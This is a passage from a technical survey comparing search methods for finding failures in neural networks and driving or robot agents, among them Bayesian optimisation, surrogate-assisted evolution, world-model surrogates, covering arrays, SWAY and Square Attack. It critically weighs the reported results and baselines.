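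BayesWarp found more failures on every network than ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen, which all use neuron activity to guide their mutations. Since coverage is a poor guide to failures, beating these tools is only weak evidence for Bayesian optimisation. The comparison with random choice tests Bayesian optimisation more directly, and the surrogate seems to multiply the number of failures by 20.

That result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. On all six networks, the random version's count is 5% of BayesWarp's to the printed decimal, and six separate measurements would hardly ever agree so closely. The result for digits is also surprising. With one cell, the guided search chooses only how much to brighten or darken a single region, and 10,000 random draws should cover those possibilities densely. Yet with random draws, the share of images with at least one failure fell from 47% to 3%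 on LeNet-4.

Even if the counts are right, the random version is a weak baseline because it accepts every change, whether or not the score improves. A simple hill climber that kept only improvements would have been a fairer test of what the Gaussian process adds.

Most of the failures BayesWarp found seem faithful to the original images. On a similarity score from CLIP, a network that compares the content of images, 71.3% of them reached at least 0.8, against 57.7% for NSGen, the next best method on this measure.

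### Starting positions that break a world model

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) provides a cleaner comparison with random search. It tests world models, which are networks that predict what will happen in an environment after a given series of actions. A robot can use such a model to plan, so a bad prediction can lead to a bad action.

The main experiment used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. Each strategy was a starting position, given by the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the agent, the block and the goal. Shi and colleagues took five values for each of the six coordinates, which gave 15,625 combinations, and removed those with objects too close together, leaving 12,016. To score a position, they ran the simulator with eight random seeds and averaged the four largest prediction errors.

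Each method had 64 evaluations, about 0.5% of the candidates, and 64 separate runs. A run succeeded if it found a position with a score of at least 1.60:

| Method | Successful runs | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10.9% | 1.512 |
| GP-UCB | 40.6% | 1.547 |
| BasinLens | 54.7% | 1.572 |

BasinLens, the researchers' own method, adds local candidates to those that GP-UCB proposes. It generates them by changing one coordinate at a time in each of the four best positions so far. It also gives some weight to closeness to good positions and to novelty when making the final choice.

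Both guided methods do much better than random search by this measure. Random search's success rate suggests that only about 20 of the 12,016 positions reach the threshold, and learning from earlier scores should help when such positions are this rare. But the average best scores are close, with random search only 4% below BasinLens, so a tester who needs a bad starting position, but not one of the very worst, would gain much less from a guided method.

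The difference between BasinLens and GP-UCB is less certain. At the 1.60 threshold it could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and Shi and colleagues call it descriptive. Averaged over 16 thresholds from 1.50 to 1.65, the success rate was 57.2% for BasinLens and 47.4% for GP-UCB, a statistically significant difference.

The ranking also changed with the search space. When only the agent's starting position varied, GP-UCB found one of the top 2% of positions in 87.5% of runs and BasinLens in 86.7%. On a small grid of 431 combinations, random search reached the top 5% more often than standard BasinLens (82.8% against 80.3%), but two BasinLens variants exceeded 96%. In four tests with Atari games, where a strategy was mainly a short series of actions, random search or UCB did best.

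Shi and colleagues checked that the failures were not due to chance. On new seeds, and with neighbouring positions included, the average error was 1.252 around eight of the highest-scoring positions and 0.546 around eight random ones. In one case they describe from a different environment, moving the agent's start raised the model's error in predicting the agent's position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels.

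### SAMOTA

An evolutionary search can also use a surrogate for most of its evaluations. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, used this approach to test Pylot, a driving system with several neural networks, in the CARLA simulator, where one simulated drive took five to ten minutes. Their method, SAMOTA, looks for violations of the same six kinds of requirement as MORLOT.

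SAMOTA combines three surrogates: a Gaussian process (Kriging), a polynomial and a small neural network. It uses their weighted average as the prediction and the largest difference between any two as the uncertainty. If the surrogates predict 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.5. An evolutionary algorithm then runs for many generations using only these predictions. For each requirement not yet violated, SAMOTA simulates the drive with the highest predicted score, which may reveal a violation. It also simulates the drive with the greatest uncertainty, to improve the surrogates where they are weakest.

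For the local search that follows, SAMOTA takes the best 20% of the drives simulated so far, groups similar ones, and fits a separate surrogate to each group. In a preliminary test, separate surrogates worked significantly better than a single one fitted to all of these drives, probably because a single model smooths over the differences between distant regions.

In two hours, SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations, while the evolutionary methods MOSA and FITEST, which simulated every drive, completed about five. Over 20 runs, SAMOTA violated significantly more requirements than MOSA, FITEST or random search. MOSA and FITEST did not significantly beat random search, which is unsurprising after five generations. A much longer run would probably narrow SAMOTA's lead, as Ul Haq and colleagues acknowledge.

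The surrogates need data before they are useful. In two-hour tests, SAMOTA trailed MOSA for the first 40 minutes when it started without any. A version that started with earlier results led throughout, but those results came from 587 simulated drives, which would take at least 49 hours at five minutes each. By the end, the two SAMOTA versions no longer differed significantly. It therefore makes sense to use earlier results if they already exist, but not to produce them for a single two-hour test.

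### DreamTest

The surrogates in SAMOTA predict a score directly from the settings of a test. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, published in October 2026, instead use a world model as the surrogate. They test agents trained by reinforcement learning, and their surrogate learns from the log of that training, which records what the agent observed and did at every step. Given a new test, the world model generates several possible episodes, including the agent's actions. The failure score of one episode is

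Σ P(episode ends at step t) × P(failure if it ends at step t),

and DreamTest averages this over the episodes. Suppose an episode ends at step 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and the predicted chances of failure are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425.

Xu and colleagues tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive a car around a track, all in simulation. Each method proposed 50 tests for the real simulator. They counted only new failures, meaning those with settings that the training log did not already list as failing. The table gives averages over ten runs, using each surrogate's best search algorithm:

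| Task | DreamTest, ten models | Best other surrogate | Best without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

DreamTest's lead over the other surrogates was significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. Gaussian processes did badly on parking, which has 24 variables, finding at most 2.8 new failures. DreamTest also had more data than the other surrogates, which learned only from the settings and final outcomes. But the extra data doesn't explain the whole gain. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained world model but predicted failure without generating episodes, the quality of its ranking fell by more than half on the driving task and hardly at all on the humanoid. The humanoid's settings describe its starting posture, which may largely determine whether it falls.

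Comparing methods by the number of simulator runs favours surrogates when the simulator is fast, because it ignores training time. Training ten world models for the humanoid takes about 200 minutes on one machine. If a simulator run took 30 seconds, the same time would allow 400 more runs, in which the best method without a surrogate would find about 32 failures at its usual rate. DreamTest compares better if the tester reuses the trained models or if each run involves a physical robot.

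### When the surrogate is wrong about rare failures

If a surrogate predicts a failure that does not occur, the tester wastes one simulator run but discovers the error. But if it predicts a pass for a test that would fail, the search may never run that test, leaving the error uncorrected.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a surrogate when failures are rare. In the parking task, only 1.4% of the tests fail with the final agent, so a surrogate that always predicts a pass is right 98.6% of the time but finds no failures. Xu and colleagues therefore use the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.014 for a random one on this task. DreamTest scored 0.120, the best other surrogate 0.061 and the Gaussian process 0.048, all much better than chance but far from reliable.

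An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty helps only if the surrogate is uncertain where its predictions may be wrong. With fixed hyperparameters, the variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the evaluated strategies are but not on how they scored. Suppose a candidate lies halfway between two evaluated strategies and has a similarity of 0.9 to each. If both scored 0 without noise, the predicted mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.15. If the candidate were in a narrow failure region with a score of 3, that score would be 20 standard deviations above the prediction, so the model would give it almost no probability. Fitting a shorter length scale would raise the uncertainty, but the data would support one only if the scores already showed sharp changes.

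SAMOTA's use of disagreement between its three surrogates has a similar limit. The surrogates learn from the same simulated drives, so if none of those drives came near a rare failure, all three can make the same wrong prediction.

Training data from an older version of an agent can also be wrong. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking tests with the final agent, 71 of the recorded failures (around 60%) became passes, and 20 passes became failures. A surrogate trained on the log therefore learns partly about weaknesses the agent no longer has. Parking slots absent from the training data were even harder. For these, DreamTest ranked a failing test above a passing one only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

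An accurate surrogate can also lead the search back to failures that are already known. On the driving task, a genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but only 3.8 were new. The other 33.0 exactly repeated failures from the training log, which the algorithm had used as starting points. Ranking 3,000 fresh candidates instead found 12.2 new failures. With the same genetic algorithm, two less accurate surrogates found 5.5 and 6.7 new failures, more than DreamTest did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the noisier scores from these surrogates let the search drift away from known failures.

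A tester can estimate how many failures a surrogate misses by simulating a random sample of the tests that the surrogate rejects. If none of 100 fails, the failure rate among the rejected tests is below 3%, with 95% confidence. This would not help with the parking agent, because 3% is more than twice its overall failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 runs without a failure, 12 times as many runs as each method was allowed in the experiment.

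## Making the search space smaller

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Even if each value could only move up or down by a fixed amount, there would be 2^150,528 possible perturbations, a number with more than 45,000 digits. No search can cover more than a tiny part of that space, so testers usually search a smaller one.

### What a smaller space gains and loses

Let S be the full space and R the part that the tester searches. The worst strategy in R can't do more damage than the worst in S, because S contains everything in R. The shortfall of a search in R therefore has two parts:

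max over S − found = (max over S − max over R) + (max over R − found).

The first bracket is the damage that the tester has ruled out by choosing R. The second is the damage in R that the search fails to find. Shrinking R usually reduces the second bracket, but it can only increase the first or leave it unchanged. Here is an invented example, with drops in accuracy in percentage points:

| Space | True worst case | Found with 1,000 evaluations | Found with 1,000,000 |
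|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 12 | 36 |
| Reduced | 25 | 23 | 25 |

The right amount of reduction depends on how many evaluations the tester can run. With 1,000 evaluations, the tester does better in the reduced space, even though that space excludes the worst strategies, but with a million it does better in the full space.

The benefit of a smaller search space also depends on which strategies remain in it. If 1% of strategies in the full space are damaging but only 0.1% in the reduced space are, random search will need ten times as many draws on average to find one in the reduced space, however few variables it has.

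### Blocks, frequencies and settings

One way to reduce the number of variables is to make each one control a block of pixels. The perturbation is then δ = Bz, where z is a short list of numbers and B is a fixed rule that copies each number to every pixel in its block. With blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, a 224 × 224 photograph has 49 blocks, or 147 variables for three colour channels.

Changing a block of pixels together assumes that neighbouring pixels should change in the same direction. Suppose a block has four pixels, and raising each by one unit changes the margin score by 3, −3, 3 and −3. Moving each pixel one unit in its own harmful direction raises the score by 12, while moving all four in the same direction leaves it unchanged.

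*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) is an early attack of this kind. It limits each pixel's change to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and treats the network as roughly linear within that limit. A linear function is highest when every pixel is at one end of its allowed range, so DeepSearch considers only the two ends. It starts with all pixels at their lowest allowed values, raises one block at a time to the highest, and measures the effect of each change with one query. It then combines the changes that helped. If the network still labels the image correctly, DeepSearch splits each block into four and repeats. As printed, the algorithm stops splitting at 2 × 2 pixels, so it could never find the alternating pattern above.

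The blocks saved many queries. These are the average numbers for two undefended networks, on which every version succeeded for all 1,000 images:

| Images | DeepSearch, single pixels | DeepSearch, 4 × 4 blocks | Parsimonious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 742 | 229 | 337 |
| CIFAR-10 | 462 | 247 | 339 |

DeepSearch took its block-splitting method from the Parsimonious attack. Without blocks, it needed more queries than that attack, so its lead depended on the smaller search space as well as its own search rule.

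The starting block size mattered less once the blocks were fairly large. On ImageNet photographs, the search averaged 765 queries with 8 × 8 pixel blocks, 533 with 32 × 32 and 554 with 64 × 64. The paper's main comparison gives 561 for the same 32 × 32 setting, so the difference between the two larger sizes could easily be chance. Splitting also limits the effect of a poor starting size, because the search can move to finer blocks when coarse ones fail.

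A low-frequency search replaces the blocks with smooth wave patterns. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some varying slowly across the picture and others changing from one pixel to the next. A tester who keeps only the slowest 28 × 28 patterns in each colour channel has 2,352 variables, one sixty-fourth of the original number. One version of SimBA uses a search of this kind. The approach assumes that a smooth change can make the network fail. It almost entirely excludes the one-pixel attack, because a change to one pixel combines patterns of every frequency. On average, the slowest sixty-fourth of the patterns contain only a sixty-fourth of that change's squared L2 norm.

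Searching over the settings of a transformation reduces the space much further. A search over blur strength and rotation angle has two variables, whatever the size of the image. By choosing these variables, the tester assumes that the failures of interest come from blur and rotation. A scratch on the camera lens is outside this space because neither transformation can change only a thin line of pixels.

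### Restricting where changes may fall

A tester can also keep some pixels fixed. The perturbation is then Mδ, where M multiplies the change δ by 1 at pixels that may vary and by 0 elsewhere. BayesWarp, which changes only salient regions, and the explanation-guided tests of robot navigation both select pixels by estimating how strongly each one influences the network.

This assumes that influence on the original image predicts influence after a larger change. Suppose the damage from two pixel changes a and b, each between 0 and 1, is

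2a + 10 × max(0, b − 0.5).

At the original image, where a and b are both 0, a slight increase in b does nothing. A gradient-based map would therefore select only a and exclude b, although a can do at most 2 units of damage and b could do 5.

### Searching among realistic images

Almost every possible list of pixel values looks like static. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, show that unrestricted searches over pixels tend to produce such images too. Their tool, SINVAD, instead searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on real images. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder D turns a latent vector back into an image. The tester searches for a change z to the latent vector and tests the network on

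x̂ = D(E(x) + z).

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 784 pixels of handwritten digit images with 9 latent variables, and the 153,600 values of simulated driving images with 23. A lower maximum in the smaller space may even be desirable if the excluded strategies work only by destroying the image.

To check realism, Kang, Feldt and Yoo collected 18,000 ratings of 800 images from more than 500 people. They had designed the images to confuse a network, and people also found SINVAD's images more confusing than those from other methods, meaning that one image resembled two classes. This suggests that the search stays close to images that make sense to people. The ambiguity also creates a problem for the oracle, because a digit that people can read as either 4 or 9 has no definite correct label, and the network isn't clearly wrong to choose either.

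Latent search also works only if the decoder can produce the inputs on which the network fails. Dola and colleagues used another network's features to compare real test images with generated ones, and found that 89.7% of the runway images but only 27.4% of the driving images had at least one generated image close to them. A search through the driving decoder could therefore miss failures close to most of the real images.

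### Fixed levels and covering arrays

A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, so testers often allow only a few fixed levels. This is safe if accuracy changes slowly between levels. For example, if accuracy changes by at most 0.4 points per degree and the levels are 10 degrees apart, every angle in the range is within 5 degrees of a tested one, so the tester underestimates the worst accuracy loss by at most 2 points. Without such a bound, a network could pass at 10 and 20 degrees but fail badly between 13 and 17.

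Fixed levels make it possible to count combinations, and combinatorial interaction testing selects a small set of them. It uses a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per factor. In a t-way covering array, every combination of levels for any t factors appears in at least one row. Here is a 2-way array for three factors that are either on or off:

| Test | Blur | Noise | Brightness |
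|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of on and off, so four tests, rather than the full eight, cover every pair of settings. But none of the four has all three factors on, so they miss a failure of the network that occurs only in that case.

The savings grow with the number of factors and levels. With four factors at six levels each, there are 1,296 strategies. Blur and noise alone have 36 pairs of levels, and each test covers one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 36 tests. (Exactly 36 is impossible, because it would require two orthogonal Latin squares of order six, which do not exist. The true minimum is therefore at least 37.)

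In the earlier example, where the levels of blur, noise and brightness may add up to at most 5, a 2-way array always contains the best strategy, (2, 3, 0), which causes a drop of 19 points. The array must include a test with blur at 2 and noise at 3, and the limit then forces brightness to 0. The 21 strategies whose levels add up to exactly 5 cover every allowed pair, so they form such an array. A random sample of 21 different strategies from the 56 allowed would include the best one only 37.5% of the time.

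The guarantee depends on the limit. Without the limit, the array might combine blur 2 and noise 3 with brightness 5, which offsets much of the harm from noise, and the drop would be only 9 points. A covering array ensures that each pair of levels occurs in some test, but another factor in that test can hide the pair's effect.

### CIT4DNN

CIT4DNN applies covering arrays to a latent space. Dola and colleagues divided the range of each latent variable into 20 intervals of equal probability. Digits have nine latent variables, which gives 512 billion combinations. A 3-way array covered every allowed combination of intervals for any three variables with about 14,700 tests. Covering only pairs took 528 to 832 tests across five data sets.

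The tester can also request rare inputs, which correspond to latent vectors unusually far from the centre. Two digit classifiers disagreed on 5.2% of the tests from the most common 99% of the distribution, and on 19.6% of those from a very rare region. The researchers checked realism only for the common inputs, so some of the extra disagreements could come from badly drawn digits. The tester also can't tell from a disagreement which classifier is wrong, if either is.

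Dola and colleagues report that CIT4DNN found 6.5 times as many faults as SINVAD and ran 90 times faster. It is fast partly because a tester can reuse the array, which depends on the number of latent variables and not on the tested network. However, the method doesn't learn where a particular network is weak. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that rare inputs may not expose a network's vulnerabilities. Guo, Tao and colleagues add that black-box methods that manipulate labels or latent spaces often have trouble keeping the generated inputs meaningful.

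### Predicting large combinations from small ones

TESTIFAI, the tool that Arif and colleagues ran on five networks, measures combinations of up to two factors and predicts the rest. If each factor has five levels plus "off", it measures 91 of the 216 possible settings for three factors, or 171 of the 1,296 for four.

The predictions come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the measured results into groups using questions such as "is blur above level 2?" and predicts the average outcome of the group a new combination falls into. Training on the smallest combinations first gave lower errors than training on the same number of randomly selected measurements.

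For three factors, measuring 91 combinations instead of 216 saves 58% of the network runs. TESTIFAI also stops measuring a combination early when accuracy has settled over successive batches of images. This raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the four image networks but did not help on the text network. Measuring all 216 combinations took about 47 hours for one of the five networks.

Arif and colleagues report that over 90% of the 216 predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but the forest's training data included the results for 91 of those combinations. A harder test used only combinations with all three factors at levels 3 to 5, none of which appeared in the training data. The error in the predicted average accuracy for these combinations reached 10.9 points on one network. The researchers also used some measured three-factor results to choose the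 forest's settings, and a tester with a new network would have to collect such results first.

The forest also can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured, because each prediction is an average of measured results. If the worst pair leaves accuracy at 40%, the forest will never predict less than 40% for three factors, even if the true figure is 15%. This limit matters in practice because accuracy tended to fall as Arif and colleagues added factors. TESTIFAI is therefore better suited to estimating average accuracy over many combinations than to finding the most damaging one. Arif and colleagues suggest measuring a few three-factor combinations when testers suspect strong interactions, which would also add some lower results to the forest's training data.

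### Discarding half the candidates at a time

SWAY, short for "the sampling way", keeps all the factors and levels but discards candidates in large groups. Zhang and colleagues, who combined input, label and parameter perturbations in one formulation, adapted it to perturbation strategies:

1. Split the candidates into two halves.
2. Evaluate one representative of each half.
3. Drop the half whose representative did less damage, and repeat until few candidates remain.

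Five splits, using ten evaluations, reduce 1,000 candidate strategies to 500, 250, 125, 63 and then 32. Scoring the remaining 32 to find the best one brings the total to 42 evaluations. At an hour of training per evaluation, this would take less than two days, compared with almost six weeks to score all 1,000.

*"Sampling" as a Baseline Optimizer for Search-based Software Engineering* (Chen, Nair and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original method, SWAY. To split the candidates, SWAY picks one at random and takes the candidate furthest from it as the first representative. The second representative is the candidate furthest from the first. SWAY then ranks all the candidates by their position along the line between the two representatives and cuts the list in the middle. If neither representative is better, it keeps searching both halves.

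In the blur example, the representatives might be (5, 0, 0), which scores 10, and (0, 5, 0), which scores 15. SWAY would keep the half nearer to pure noise. That half contains the best strategy, (2, 3, 0), but SWAY would drop (3, 2, 0), even though it scores 18, more than either representative.

This procedure assumes that similar strategies have similar scores and that the tester can measure similarity. Chen and colleagues found that the procedure did far worse than standard evolutionary algorithms when every decision was a yes or a no. They fixed this by grouping candidates with similar numbers of "yes" decisions and comparing representatives within each group. Zhang and colleagues don't say how to measure the distance between their strategies, which can include on/off choices and random seeds.

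Chen and colleagues tested SWAY on 12 software engineering cases, such as planning projects and choosing product features. SWAY started with 10,000 candidates and made 16 to 168 evaluations, while the evolutionary algorithms made 2,432 to 26,146. SWAY's counts seem to leave out scoring the candidates that remain at the end, since splitting 10,000 candidates seven times takes 14 evaluations and leaves about 78 candidates. Even with those added, SWAY would need far fewer evaluations than the evolutionary algorithms.

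The table shows in how many of the 12 cases each method did better than the evolutionary algorithm or showed no statistically significant difference from it. The last column gives the result of simply evaluating all 10,000 random candidates:

| Quality of the solutions | SWAY | All 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the best known Pareto front | 8 | 11 |
| Even spread along the front | 11 | 11 |
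| Number of solutions on the front | 6 | 12 |
| Combined measure (hypervolume) | 8 | 11 |

These results support using SWAY as a quick first attempt, which is how Chen and colleagues present it. A large random sample did about as well as evolution, which shows that good solutions were fairly easy to find in these problems, but the random sample took 52 hours in total and SWAY took 25 minutes. None of the cases involved a neural network, so they are only indirect evidence for using SWAY on perturbation strategies.

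SWAY is least useful when a failure is isolated, meaning that one strategy is very damaging but its neighbours are not. Evaluating the representatives then gives no information about that strategy, so it has about an even chance of being kept at each split and about a 3% chance of remaining after five. Including the chance that it is itself chosen as a representative, 42 evaluations find it about 4% of the time, the same as 42 random draws from the 1,000 candidates.

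The starting pool also limits the search because SWAY, unlike mutation and crossover, never creates new candidates. *Beyond Evolutionary Algorithms for Search-based Software Engineering* (2017), by three of the same researchers, points out that sampling can miss solutions absent from the initial population. Ten factors, each with five levels plus "off", have about 60 million combinations, so a pool of 1,000 contains fewer than one in 60,000 of them.

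## Evolutionary, reinforcement-learning and model-based search compared

Researchers rarely test all three families of search on the same problem. Most compare a new method with random search or with older methods from its own family. An early exception is *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which used one method from each family, plus random search, to look for the strongest sequence of attacks against a network.

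### A four-way comparison from 2020

In an attack sequence, each attack algorithm starts from the image that the previous one produced. A correction step between attacks cuts the total change back to the allowed size, so a longer sequence can't succeed just by changing the image more. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, and each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

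For this limit, the pool held six attacks and a "do nothing" option. Each attack had eight levels of strength and eight possible numbers of steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 options for each place in the sequence. Three places give 448³, or about 90 million sequences. (The number of truly different ones is smaller, because "do nothing" ignores both settings.) The searches scored sequences on training images, and the final measure was robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack:

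| Method | Sequences tried | Search time | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 100 | 8 hours | 52.09% |
| Reinforcement learning | Not reported | 5 GPU-days | 51.44% |
| Bayesian optimisation | Not reported | 5 GPU-days | 50.02% |
| NSGA-II | About 420 | 3 GPU-days | 49.18% |

The reinforcement learning agent was a small recurrent network that generated sequences and received a reward for strong ones. Bayesian optimisation used a random forest as its surrogate. Mao and colleagues concluded that NSGA-II suited the problem best, partly because it has no extra model to train.

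The table is weak evidence for that ranking. It gives one result per method, with no repeated runs or measure of spread, although all four searches involve chance. The budgets were also unequal. If a tester wants a sequence from the best 0.1% of the space, random search has a 10% chance of drawing one in 100 tries, but a 34% chance in 420, the number NSGA-II had. At a rate of 100 tries every 8 hours, random search could have made 900 in three days, which would raise the chance to 59%.

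Random search and reinforcement learning both did worse than the best single attack in their pool, which reached 50.12% on its own. If random search drew from the same levels as the other methods, it had about a 97% chance of trying at least one sequence containing that attack at full strength with 100 steps or more. Such a sequence should have come close to 50.12%. The penalty for slow attacks doesn't explain the gap, because under the printed formula each extra step counts only as much as a thousandth of an image. Perhaps random search drew its settings in some other way, but the baseline looks too weak to be very informative.

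NSGA-II's winning sequence ran the strongest attack twice and then added a different one. It beat AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, by only 0.07 points, or seven images in 10,000. Its practical advantage was speed, since it needed 800 gradient evaluations and AutoAttack needed 4,850.

### Does the order hold?

The ranking of these methods varies across later comparisons. Random search matched MORLOT's Q-learning once the program counted collisions the same way for both, and greedy search or an ordinary genetic algorithm beat TESTNAV's version of NSGA-II in five of eight comparisons. When Xu and colleagues tested simulated agents, no search algorithm was best on all three tasks, even when they all used the same world model as the surrogate.

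Two recent experiments outside testing are useful because they vary little besides the search method. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares ways to design networks, using the same starting design, training recipe and evaluation for each. Evolution and random search each won on three tasks. The researchers suggest that the search space contained many good designs, which would give guided search little advantage over random search.

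*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) found that learned search outperformed random search. Its search uses reinforcement learning to improve a model that proposes reward functions, and every proposal requires a separate training run. The random baseline used the same model with its parameters frozen, and it searched the same space with the same number of training runs. Its proposals started slightly better but didn't improve over seven rounds, and its final result was 2.7% below that of the learned search. This is a much better baseline than one that compares 100 random draws with several days of guided search. However, *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites several studies in which simple random search, improving one solution step by step, was competitive with reinforcement learning on control problems and even in the later training of language models.

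For driving tests, combining two families of search may work better than using either alone. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane road with one other car. A deep Q-network first learned to drive the other car so that it caused collisions. A genetic algorithm then replayed the successful actions with different starting positions, lanes and speeds. A collision counted as a valid failure only if the other car had left a safe distance.

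With the same evaluation budget, the combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the deep Q-network alone. Part of this gain probably comes from the larger search space, since the agent controlled the other car's driving but not where the cars started. The result therefore supports searching over both driving and starting positions more clearly than it supports genetic algorithms. Humeniuk and colleagues found fewer distinct groups of failures when they ran the two searches in parallel than when they ran them one after the other.

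### Square Attack and the case for structured random search

Square Attack, the baseline that RIBA beat clearly on only one of three ordinary networks, is the best argument for trying something simple first. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it from a very short loop:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full allowed amount at random.
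2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, randomly set the change throughout the square to the full amount up or down.
3. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the network misclassifies the image or the budget runs out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 × 224 photograph, they start at 50 pixels across and end at 3.

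The paper calls this random search, but each draw modifies the best image so far, unlike the blind sampling used as a baseline elsewhere. The attack is in effect an evolution strategy with one parent and one child, and it needs no surrogate, gradient or trained agent.

On ImageNet photographs, it did better than two versions of CMA-ES that changed squares on a fixed grid. Each entry gives the failure rate, then the average and median queries for successful attacks:

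| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, continuous | 0.8% / 630 / 259 | 0.0% / 270 / 143 | 0.1% / 219 / 107 |
| CMA-ES, discrete | 2.3% / 424 / 20 | 1.2% / 417 / 20 | 0.5% / 211 / 2 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% / 197 / 24 | 0.0% / 73 / 11 | 0.0% / 31 / 1 |

The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. Square Attack also had a higher success rate than an attack based on Bayesian optimisation throughout the first 200 queries, where Bayesian optimisation should be strongest. That comparison is less exact because the Bayesian results came from a separate sample of 500 images.

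Most of the advantage comes from the shape of the changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401, more than the 270 for continuous CMA-ES. Squares with independent signs inside them averaged 153. Replacing the stripes with a random start raised the average only from 73 to 91, but raised the median from 11 to 26.

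Squares work well because a convolutional network processes an image with small square filters. If the attack changes 36 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square completely fills the filter at 16 positions, a 3 × 12 strip at 10, and a 2 × 18 strip at none. The attack therefore uses knowledge about the network, even though its search rule is almost trivial. That knowledge may help little on another kind of network or with perturbations other than pixel changes.

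Square Attack can beat white-box attacks when gradients are misleading. Researchers tested both kinds of attack, with an L2 limit of 2.0, on a handwritten-digit network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Projected gradient descent with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left 16.7%.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mixed results might seem to follow from a famous theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two search algorithms A and B, and any number m of evaluations,

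Σ P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, B).

Here y₁, …, y_m are the observed scores, in order, and the sum runs over every objective function f from a finite set of strategies to a finite set of scores. Repeated evaluations of the same strategy do not count. Averaged over all these functions, every algorithm does equally well by any measure based on the observed scores.

Suppose, for example, that there are three strategies, and each either causes a failure (1) or doesn't (0), so there are eight possible objective functions. Algorithm A always tries strategy 1 and then strategy 2. Algorithm B also starts with strategy 1, but then tries strategy 2 if it saw a failure and strategy 3 if it didn't. Each algorithm observes each of the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 for two of the eight functions, so each finds a failure in six cases out of eight. B gains nothing by adapting, because the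 first score gives no information about the others.

Real networks differ from the case the no-free-lunch theorem describes. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* sharpens the theorem by giving the exact condition under which it holds. All algorithms have equal average performance over a set of objective functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's scores among the strategies. Their later paper, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, also states that every function in the set must be equally likely.

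Limiting how steeply the objective can change is enough to break the condition. In the example with blur, noise and brightness, the drop in accuracy ranges from 0 to 19 points, but changing one factor by one level never changes it by more than 7. Shuffling the scores could put the 0 next to the 19. If a tester knows that no relevant network's accuracy changes that sharply, the set of possible objective functions isn't closed under permutation, and the theorem no longer implies that all search methods perform equally well on average.

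Igel and Toussaint also calculate how rare closed sets are. For eight strategies with two possible scores, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷ possible sets. This result is less persuasive than the argument about steepness, because real testing problems are not drawn at random from all possible sets.

So comparisons on real networks can be meaningful, and *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) makes a similar case for small structured problems. But showing that the theorem doesn't apply doesn't show which algorithm is better. Wolpert and Macready's warning against generalising from a few test problems still holds, so a win on CIFAR-10 images is weak evidence of how the algorithms would compare in driving tests. The theorem also doesn't account for computing time, which often decides the choice in practice.

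### Choosing a method

Which search to try first depends mostly on four properties of the testing problem. Much of the reasoning below follows *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers testing robots, cars, aircraft and similar systems in simulation.

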